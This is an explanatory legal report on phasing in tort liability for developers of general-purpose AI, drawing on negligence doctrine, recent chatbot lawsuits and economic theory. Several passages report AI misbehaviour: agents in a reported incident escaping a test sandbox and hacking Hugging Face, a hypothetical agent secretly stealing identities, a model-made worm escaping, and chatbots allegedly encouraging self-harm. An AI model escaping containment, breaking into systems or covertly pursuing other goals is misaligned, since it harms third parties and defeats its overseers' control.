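# Phasing in liability for developers of general-purpose AI

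## What does it mean to phase in liability?

Phasing in liability, or staged liability, means making a firm legally responsible for harm in steps, under a rule that a lawmaker or court sets in advance. A legislature that wants the makers of a new technology to pay for injuries can impose full liability at once or start with part of it. For example, it can set a low cap on damages and raise it every few years, grant protection from liability that narrows over time, or impose a duty that begins only when someone reports a problem. Judges have a narrower choice. Some courts can announce a new rule and apply it only to later events.

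Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States now face the choice over general-purpose AI models, or foundation models, which other firms can build into many products. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a narrow model might drive a car or diagnose diseases, but not both. A general-purpose model can write software, answer customers and summarise medical notes. Much of the harm it contributes to therefore reaches people through another firm's product or through what a user does with the model. American courts have only recently begun to hear the first large batch of suits over this downstream harm.

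### From developer to victim

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions. The clinic pays an AI company for access to its general-purpose model, writes instructions for the model and adds its own patient leaflets. A father asks the chatbot how much fever medicine to give his four-year-old daughter. The answer is several times the safe dose. He follows it, and the girl suffers liver damage.

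The AI company is the developer, the firm that trains the model and releases it. The clinic is the deployer, the firm that builds the model into its own product or uses it in its own business. The father is the user and his daughter is the victim, though one person is often both. EU law calls a developer a "provider", and the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, also splits the deployer's role in two. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a "system provider" supplies an application and a "deployer" uses it under its own authority. A clinic that built its own chatbot would be both.

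Real chains are often longer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes several deployers working in sequence or side by side on one model, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count seven stages between the chip designer and the end user. For example, a software company might have trained the model further on medical texts before the clinic bought it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine such intermediaries. These companies are useful because the original developer rarely has the sector knowledge to adapt its model to every trade, but their changes can also weaken the model's safety features, sometimes by accident.

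This arrangement is legally awkward because it divides knowledge between the developer and the clinic. The developer knows its model's limits and common failures but has little idea who will use it or for what, and may not know that the clinic exists. The clinic knows its patients but very little about the model. Single-purpose software seldom has this problem. A company that sells a dose calculator, for example, knows what its customers will use it for. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and the customer of a single-task system often build it together, so both can foresee what might go wrong.

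### What the family would have to prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law provides a remedy. The victim, or someone acting for the victim, can sue in civil court to make the person responsible pay. Prosecutors are not involved, and the defendant does not face prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for injuries, to deter conduct that causes them, and sometimes to punish. Most tort law in the United States is state law, and judges made most of it case by case.

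The most common claim is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The girl's family would have to prove four things against the developer.

The family would first have to show that the developer owed the girl a duty of care. A firm owes a general duty of care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). This duty does not depend on a contract, so it would not matter that the family never signed one with the developer. The family would then have to show that the developer breached the duty, perhaps by never testing the model on children's doses, or by testing it, seeing the errors and releasing it anyway. They must also show damage of a kind that courts recognise, which liver injury plainly is. If the bad answer had only cost the father a week's wages,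 the claim would be weaker, because courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

That leaves causation, which has two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and the link between the two must be direct enough that a court thinks it fair to hold the developer responsible. Lawyers call the second part proximate cause, and it usually excludes injuries that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated. The developer's lawyers could, for example, blame the clinic's instructions to the model or argue that the father should have read the packet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether existing liability law can handle general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because many firms and people share responsibility.

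Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. This standard has traditionally applied to people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas. If it applied to the developer, evidence of thorough testing would not be a defense, though the family would still have to prove causation and damage.

Product liability covers makers and sellers whose defective products injure people. In the United States, the victim generally must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One argument for product liability is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person it hurt. Under the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the claimant similarly must prove a defect, the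 damage and the link between them. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. In the United States, some product rules are strict, others closely resemble negligence, and the mixture varies from state to state, so Van der Merwe and his co-authors consider it too simple to classify product liability there as strict liability, as textbooks often do. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, while the EU directive expressly includes it.

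### What a timetable can vary

A lawmaker who wants to stage liability has five things to adjust:

- Who is liable. The clinic alone might answer for the girl's injury in the first years, with the developer joining it later. Or the law might start with the largest developers and reach small ones afterwards.
- For which harms. The EU directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill on liability for AI products, would add financial and reputational injury. A legislature could begin with the shorter list and lengthen it.
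- Under what standard. A developer might at first pay only for recklessness, which means knowingly running a serious risk, then for negligence, and at the last stage for any harm that a defect causes.
- Up to what sum. A cap might limit the family to $500,000 now and $5 million in six years' time.
- From what event. Liability can begin on a calendar date, or when something happens. The developer might owe nothing for wrong doses until a hospital reports one to it, and become liable for any that follow if it does not act.

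These settings interact, so it can be hard to tell which of two stages puts a heavier burden on the developer. Suppose the girl's care will cost $3 million. Under negligence with no cap, if the family has a one-in-four chance of proving carelessness, the developer's expected bill is $750,000. Under strict liability with a $500,000 cap, the bill cannot exceed $500,000 even if the family is certain to win. Leaving lawyers' fees aside, strict liability looks harsher but costs the developer less in this case, and the family, if it wins, recovers a sixth of its costs.

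The starting point also matters, because tort law covers new technologies by default, even without a statute. If a legislature creates a new claim against developers that begins in 2030, the family can still sue for negligence in 2028. To reduce liability in the early years, the legislature has to remove some of what already exists, usually through a cap or a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects defendants who meet stated conditions. Staged liability can therefore mean adding new claims in steps, or removing some existing liability and then restoring it in steps. A developer's position in the first year will differ greatly between the two.

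Ordinary tort law also develops slowly, but this differs from phasing in liability. Years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before a court has decided anything. Developers know that the law may change, but not when or in which direction. Phasing in liability reduces some of this uncertainty by setting a schedule.

### Which injuries fall under the new law

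Once a legislature has picked a date, it still has to decide which event must occur after that date for the new law to apply. A clause called the transition rule specifies the event, which may be the defendant's conduct, the release of the product or the filing of the lawsuit.

Suppose a new statute makes developers and deployers liable for harm like the girl's, and its key date is 1 January 2028. The developer released its model in June 2027. The clinic opened its chatbot in March 2028. In April, the developer's staff read reports of wrong doses for children but did not change the model. The girl was hurt in May, and her family sued in October.

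| Transition rule | What must come after 1 January 2028 | Claim against the developer | Claim against the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The act or failure to act that caused the harm | Outside for the training and release in 2027; inside for ignoring the reports in April 2028 | Inside |
| Release | The product's first arrival on the market | Outside, if the model is the product in question | Inside |
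| Suit | The filing of the lawsuit | Inside | Inside |

So whether the new law covers an injury can depend on a single clause. The outcomes differ more for earlier victims. Suppose another clinic's chatbot, running on the same model, harmed a boy in August 2027, and his parents also sued in October 2028. A suit rule would bring his whole case under the new statute, but a release rule would exclude it. A conduct rule would also exclude it, because everything that led to his injury happened in 2027.

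All three kinds of clause appear in current laws and bills. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would shield developers when licensed professionals use their tools for clients, would cover acts or omissions from 1 December 2025. The EU directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The AI LEAD bill would cover every suit filed after enactment, regardless of when the harm or the conduct took place.

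Each clause has its own problems. A release date is easy to establish for a lawnmower but less clear for a model that its developer keeps changing. The law firm Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification or update after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new European regime. A rule based on when the developer acted is also hard to apply, because the relevant training, testing and monitoring may take months and fall on both sides of the date. A rule based on when the lawsuit is filed is easier to apply, because the filing date is rarely in doubt. The objection is that it may unfairly make the developer pay under a standard that did not exist when it made its decisions.

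Lawyers call such a law retroactive, because it attaches new legal consequences to conduct from before it took effect. American legislatures may generally pass retroactive laws if they make their intention clear, according to the encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)*. If they don't, courts tend to read the law as not retroactive. In the leading case, *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a suit over sexual harassment at work was already pending when Congress passed a civil rights statute in 1991. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a presumption against retroactivity and held that part of the statute did not cover claims that arose before it took effect. An American legislature that wants a suit rule should therefore state it explicitly in the statute.

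### Liability and regulation

Many of the dates in AI statutes mark the start of regulation, meaning duties that a public agency enforces, rather than the start of liability. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain users documentation about them, and requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and protect them against cyberattack. If the clinic's supplier neglects these duties, an agency can act before anyone is hurt. But any fine goes to the state, and the breach may give the girl's family no claim. Compensation in Europe comes from other laws. According to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*, the Act's obligations grow with the level of risk, while liability stays mostly with national law, including the national laws that carry out EU directives.

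A legislature can phase in liability or regulation without changing the other, or put both in the same statute. The AI LEAD bill, for example, would let the US Attorney General seek civil penalties and let injured people sue for damages. Van der Merwe and his co-authors would rather have both, but if they had to pick one, they would probably choose regulation, since a lawsuit normally has to wait for an injury and a company cannot pay out more than it has.

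Regulation and liability also affect each other in court, so the date a regulation takes effect can change what a victim can prove. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and the EU directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Compliance helps a defendant less, because in the United States it is usually just evidence of reasonable care, and is a full defence only if the legislature makes it one. If a duty to test models for medical errors took effect in 2028, a family suing over a test that the developer skipped in 2029 would have a better negligence case than if the duty didn't exist, even though no liability statute had changed.

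## Are AI developers already liable for downstream harm?

AI developers are probably already liable for downstream harm, but nobody can yet say how far that liability extends. American negligence law applies to them without any new statute, and product liability may apply too. So far, judges have mostly decided whether suits may go ahead, not who wins them. As of early December 2026, no reported American ruling appears to have made a model's developer pay for harm done through another firm's product.

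The closest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI personas that imitate fictional figures, celebrities and therapists. He grew attached to a persona based on a *Game of Thrones* character, his schoolwork and mood declined, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after a last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Character Technologies ran the app on its own model, so it was both developer and deployer. Google was further upstream. The founders had worked there on an earlier language model, LaMDA, and Google later supplied their company with computing power.

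In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's account is true and decide only whether it would make the defendants liable, so Conway did not find that either company had done anything wrong. The court denied a request for an immediate appeal that July, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges may follow it but don't have to.

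### Is a model a product?

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that Character.AI was a service. If the court had agreed, the product claims would have failed, because courts generally hold service providers liable only for carelessness.

Courts have also long refused to treat ideas as products. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a case in which readers fell severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court dismissed their product liability claims because the harm came from the book's ideas, not its paper and ink. The court said the book was different from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them directly. Later courts rejected similar claims over travel guides, diet books and nursing textbooks.

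Conway held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about the app's design, but not her complaints about ideas or expression within it. The design complaints included the lack of age checks or any way to exclude indecent content, and the decision to give the personas human habits such as stuttering. The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway was not prepared to call the output speech at so early a stage, so later defendants can still make that argument.

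Her distinction would weaken the claim of the girl who received the wrong dose of fever medicine, because a dose is information and the nearest precedent may be the nursing textbook. Her family would have a stronger claim if they challenged a design choice, for example by arguing that the developer should not have released a model that recommends doses without asking a child's weight. But a lawyer can describe almost any bad answer as the result of bad design, and a judge may recognize that the family is still complaining about information.

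Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes that courts stop looking for something tangible and ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. On that test, ChatGPT is a product, because everyone starts with the same underlying model. A model trained to imitate one law firm's work looks more like a service. The clinic's chatbot falls somewhere between the two, because the model is mass-produced but the instructions and leaflets are not.

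Courts disagree about whether even older software counts as a product. In litigation over social media, one California state court rejected product liability because each user's experience of a platform differs. A federal court in the same state examined the platforms' features one by one and treated the alleged defects, such as endless feeds, as product defects. If the girl's family lost this argument, they could still sue for negligence, which does not require a product.

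### Strangers and foreseeable harm

The lack of a contract between the girl and the developer is a weak defence, as it generally has been for manufacturers since *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916.

The *Garcia* defendants objected more narrowly that they had no duty to prevent the suicide. In Florida, a person generally has a duty to prevent someone else's suicide only after taking custody of them, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the companies never had custody of her son, and Conway found no authority for treating control over an app as equivalent. But Conway found a duty under another Florida rule, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" to take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. She held that Garcia had done enough by alleging that the defendants knew of the dangers when they released the app.

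A plaintiff can more easily show control by a company that runs its own app than by a developer whose model a clinic uses on its website. The developer can test how its model answers questions about children's doses and train it to refuse them, but the clinic writes the instructions and chooses the leaflets. A court could reasonably find that each controlled part of the risk.

Whether a harm is foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically one describes it. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, distinguishes malfunctions, such as a wrong dose, from alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Lior thinks the damage from malfunctions is usually foreseeable. Alignment failures are harder to judge, because experts predict them in general but can rarely predict a particular one. Lior argues that courts should use the general description, because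 otherwise companies could avoid liability by citing unpredictability they knew about when they put the system on sale.

How broadly the court defines foreseeable harm could decide a pending Florida case. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI should win easily if the test is whether it foresaw this attack, but it has a much harder case if the test is whether it foresaw that some of its users would discuss violence with a chatbot and then commit it.

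### When another firm or a user comes in between

The gunman's decision to shoot raises a further problem because it is what lawyers call an intervening cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies publicly acknowledge that people may misuse their models, so they will struggle to argue that serious misuse was unforeseeable. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. States differ on the liability of gun manufacturers, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could also differ on the liability of AI developers.

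A clinic that gives a model poor instructions is not misusing it in this sense. It is more like a manufacturer that builds a supplier's part into its own product. In Florida, the supplier is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the part into the product and this made the product defective.

Garcia used this rule against Google. Conway wrote that Google would not be liable under it merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Google denied creating any component of it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes a complex history between the companies, in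 which Google later licensed the startup's technology and rehired key engineers. Conway contrasted Garcia's case with one in which a firm had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court decided that this collaboration was not substantial participation.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* takes *Garcia* to mean that plaintiffs could sue companies throughout the AI supply chain, including foundation model developers. The ruling supports that reading only weakly, because few developers are as close to a customer as Google allegedly was to Character Technologies, and the car-seat case suggests that ordinary technical help would not be enough. The girl's family would have a better chance with the other half of the rule. The developer plainly supplied the model, so the family would need to prove only that the model itself was defective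 and caused the injury. The developer would reply that a general-purpose model is not defective just because a clinic used it for a job it did badly.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway allowed this claim to proceed because Garcia alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models. A developer that has never heard of the clinic would face little risk from such a claim.

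Sharkey sees more room for liability. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about a "bare metal" turbine to which another firm added asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine's maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos it had not supplied. Sharkey infers that a developer may have to warn, or add safeguards, when it learns that customers are retraining its model in dangerous ways. The analogy is limited because the Court was applying maritime law. The Court also confined the duty to products that require the added part, and a model doesn't require any particular clinic's instructions.

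Developers also protect themselves by contract. The developer's terms of service might make the clinic bear all the risk, and even repay whatever the developer loses in court. Such a term determines which company ends up paying, but it does not end the girl's claim, because she never agreed to it.

A defendant might also argue that the AI acted on its own. Lior recounts that when Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. But the statute creates no new claim, and the developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the clinic was at fault.

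### The suits against OpenAI

Most current litigation concerns ChatGPT. OpenAI both trains the model and runs the chatbot, so these suits test whether a developer is liable for what its users do, not for what other firms build with its model.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, his parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their main theory as strict product liability, based on the argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Most American courts now judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, according to Sharkey, but California also still allows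 the customer-expectations test.

In late January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with similar cases so one court could manage them together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers by August. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective.

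In April a federal judge declined to pause another suit, about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling was procedural, but one of the two people who died was not the user. The suit closest to the fever-medicine example was filed in October by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Unlike the girl's family, they have no clinic to sue alongside the developer.

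State governments are suing too. Florida sued first, in June, on ten counts that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on a single day in October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

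California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a different kind of harm. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply may help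 OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it does not help show that the problem was hard to foresee.

No customer or user stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face, so the case will reveal little about liability for downstream harm. It resembles a hypothetical that van der Merwe and his co-authors published in 2024, in which a model under test creates a computer worm that escapes and damages other people's machines. They thought the developer could be liable for negligence. Bonta is instead suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves. In early December, the suit was less than three weeks old and the court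 had not ruled on its merits.

### Is existing law enough?

Sharkey and Lior both think existing tort doctrines can handle AI, but Sharkey does not think lawsuits are enough. She would combine them with strict safety review before release, as the United States does for drugs, and suggests that product liability could serve until such rules exist. In support, she notes that judges extended negligence to manufacturers that had not sold directly to the injured person when cars became common, then developed strict liability for mass-produced goods. She adds that lawsuits reveal hidden risks, which is most useful while regulators still know little about a technology.

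Lior argues that even difficult cases have a remedy. Suppose the clinic had switched between three companies' models and kept no record of which one gave the dose. Under a doctrine called market share liability, each company might pay in proportion to its share of sales. Courts devised the doctrine for DES, a drug whose victims often could not identify the manufacturer years later. Lior concedes that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything else.

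Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, mostly agrees with them but would adjust some rules. He suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a hairline crack in a bottle. This would be a significant change because American courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects far more readily than to faulty designs. A developer that trained its model on too little data about children's medicine could then be liable even if it had tested the model carefully.

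*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that senior figures around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new rules, but that few precedents establish who must pay when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share the responsibility.

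These positions are compatible. Sharkey and Lior show that judges have the tools to hold developers liable, but not that judges in fifty states will use them in the same way, or soon. The history Sharkey recounts suggests that change could be slow, since almost fifty years passed between *MacPherson* and the general acceptance of strict product liability in the 1960s. Settlements slow the process further. *Garcia* was the best chance so far for an appeals court to consider a supplier's liability for another company's AI product, but it settled before one could.

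### What a low start would have to take away

A legislature that wants to begin with light liability would have to bar negligence and product liability claims that people can already bring, and decide what happens to pending suits. A state could do this only for its own law. Congress could do it nationally, but only by displacing every state's tort law.

A cap on damages for injured people would have almost no effect on California's suit against OpenAI, because Attorney General Bonta is seeking penalties, profits and court orders. To protect developers from suits like this, the legislature would have to limit the attorney general's powers.

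A legislature that enacts such a shield before the courts have ruled also cannot tell how much victims would lose. The girl's family would lose little if courts were going to reject claims against a clinic's supplier anyway, but if courts were going to follow Conway, the family might lose its only claim against a defendant that can afford $3 million in care. A statute that adds strict liability in 2030 and leaves negligence law unchanged until then avoids this problem, because it doesn't remove any claim victims might already have.

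## How does delayed liability change a developer's choices?

The main argument for delaying liability is that nobody has settled what a careful AI developer does. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that relying heavily on tort law may be premature while safety practices and social norms around AI are still changing. Judges without technical expertise could make early rulings that steer the technology in unintended ways. State attorneys general may struggle to enforce new statutes, and qualified independent auditors are scarce. Small developers may be unable to afford the lawyers needed to follow dozens of state laws. Frazier still calls lawsuits like Garcia's "unquestionably warranted".

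The history of software law partly supports this. *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers because it is hard to say what standard of care applies. Most software therefore still comes with a contract in which the developer disclaims all liability.

A period without liability produces few of the claims and court cases that insurers and judges learn from, so both groups might know little more at the end of it. This would be a difficulty for supporters of delay who argued that insurers need time to work out what to charge, an argument Frazier does not make.

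Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies to Frazier that disagreement about AI's risks is a reason to use liability. A regulator who writes safety rules in advance must first decide how dangerous the technology is, and experts disagree widely about that. Liability doesn't require that decision, because a developer pays more the more people its models hurt. The developer also knows more than a regulator about how to make its own models safer, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

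Weil shares some of Frazier's doubts about negligence. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all. He therefore favours strict liability for some harms, and helped design a Rhode Island bill that would impose it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would pay if a human who did the same would be liable, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen the theft.

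Strict liability addresses part of Frazier's worry about judges, because a court would not have to decide how much testing was reasonable. Under the Rhode Island bill, however, courts would have to apply rules about human wrongdoing to software. Society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own models, and Ramakrishnan considers liability after the fact inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. His argument supports adding regulation but gives no reason to postpone liability.

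Changing liability over time has some theoretical support. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that the best division of liability between developers and the firms that operate AI systems may vary as the technology evolves. But a legislature that fixes dates in advance has to guess when the technology will reach each stage.

### A four-year timetable

Suppose that, under a statute, a developer pays for none of the harm its model causes in the first year, 25 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and all of it in the fourth. The developer could hire a team to monitor the model's medical answers and block dangerous ones. The team would cost $20 million a year and prevent $60 million of harm a year. For simplicity, assume a dollar in year four is worth the same as a dollar today.

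| Year | Developer's share of the harm | Damages the team would save the developer | Cost of the team | Does the developer hire it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $0 | $20 million | No |
| 2 | 25% | $15 million | $20 million | No |
| 3 | 50% | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 4 | 100% | $60 million | $20 million | Yes |

The monitoring team prevents more harm than it costs in every year, but it saves the developer money only once the developer is liable for more than a third of that harm. Over the first two years, victims suffer $120 million of harm that $40 million of monitoring would have prevented. The developer may have spent those years preparing, but the timetable gives it no incentive to start early, because monitoring works as soon as it begins.

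The result is different for a safeguard that the developer has to build in before release. Suppose monitoring would not work, and the only way to prevent the harm is to remove dangerous material from the training data, at a one-off cost of $90 million. This would prevent $240 million of harm over four years and save the developer $105 million in damages: nothing in the first year, then $15 million, $30 million and $60 million. The developer should therefore pay for the fix at the start, even though it would owe no damages that year.

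This is the best case for a timetable, but the developer's profit is only $15 million, and it depends on the legislature keeping to its schedule. If there is a chance *p* that the legislature abandons the timetable before liability begins, the expected saving is $105 million × (1 − *p*), which falls below the fix's $90 million cost once *p* exceeds one seventh, or about 14 per cent. Legislatures do postpone such dates, and if each step came a year late, the developer would save only $45 million over the model's four years and would not buy the fix. It would also save only $45 million if it expected to retire the model after three years, because the other $60 million of the original saving comes in the fourth. A developer that could reuse the cleaned data in its next model would have more reason to buy the fix.

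The timetable also favours safeguards that a developer can put off. Suppose the fix and monitoring both work, but the fix costs only $70 million while four years of monitoring costs $80 million. With full liability from the first year, the developer would choose the fix. Under the timetable, it would do better to wait, paying $15 million in damages in the second year and $40 million for monitoring in the third and fourth, or $55 million in all. The public would have no protection until the third year, when the developer would start monitoring, the more expensive safeguard over four years.

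### Why promised relief weakens foresight

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) makes a general case against protecting firms from changes in the law. He argues that uncertainty about government action is much like any other business risk, and that markets usually handle such risks better than government relief does. Adler writes in *Legal Transitions* that the article overturned the conventional wisdom of its time.

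Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares legal change to flooding. If a government compensates everyone whose buildings flood, people will build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years while the government covers their flood losses. Similarly, if a firm that makes a possibly harmful product expects the government to act in full as soon as the harm comes to light, it will invest less in the product, and the likelier the harm, the less it will invest. If it expects the government to reduce the firm's losses, it will invest too much.

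A developer deciding today how thoroughly to test a model will spend less if it expects any future liability law to be phased in, even if no timetable exists yet. A legislature known for easing firms into new rules therefore weakens their incentive to prepare for rules it has not yet written.

Kaplow also thinks it can be efficient to make firms pay for harm they caused before the law changed, if the product was dangerous all along and the regulator didn't know. Firms that expect such a rule have a reason to look for hidden dangers themselves. The argument does not apply when circumstances have changed. If a product is harmless until someone invents a technology that it interferes with, charging the firm for its earlier sales would discourage something that did no damage at the time. A model that recommends overdoses for children is a hidden danger, since an overdose is as harmful in the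 year of release as three years later.

Kaplow notes that large companies with many shareholders can bear most risks without insurance, because each shareholder loses only a little. When companies do need insurance, insurers can often charge more to those that take bigger risks, whereas government relief lowers a company's costs without requiring anything in return. This argument is more persuasive for the largest AI companies than for a start-up that a single judgment could bankrupt.

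Some kinds of relief do less damage than others. For the same amount of relief, Kaplow generally prefers compensating firms for their losses to exempting their existing investments, and prefers exemptions to delaying the rule, because a delay also benefits products that firms have not yet made. He thinks applying part of a rule immediately is often better than applying all of it later, and ranks phase-ins between those two options.

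In the four-year example, the developer's shares add up to 175 per cent, the same as a flat 43.75 per cent each year. Under the flat share, the early fix would still save the developer $105 million. But the monitoring team would pay for itself from the first year, because 43.75 per cent is more than one third. With a flat share of 30 per cent, however, the developer would never hire the team.

Kaplow assumes that the new rule is good and that firms know the government's policy on relief and trust it to follow through. He accepts that an endless delay would be ideal for a harmful rule. Frazier's position is strongest when read as a prediction that early liability rules for AI will be bad. Kaplow replies to this kind of objection that the incentives are useful on average as long as the government is right more often than it is wrong. But he admits that he has not studied government behaviour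 in depth, and Frazier and Weil's disagreement is over whether judges and legislators will get AI right.

### When past safeguards are costly to replace

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, defends grandfathering, which lets people who were already active when a rule changed continue under the old one. He imagines a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago. A better and cheaper scrubber has since come onto the market. A new factory should clearly install it, but the old factory would have to pay the full price for a small improvement, so it may be better for everyone if it keeps the old one.

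In one of Shavell's examples, a firm's existing safety device leaves a 7 per cent chance of an accident that would do $700,000 of harm, an expected loss of $49,000. A new device would cost $20,000 and reduce the chance to 5 per cent. The expected loss would fall to $35,000, but the device's price would bring the total to $55,000, so the firm should keep its existing device. If the accident would instead do $900,000 of harm, and a $22,000 device would reduce the chance to 4 per cent, the total would fall from $63,000 to $58,000 and the firm should switch.

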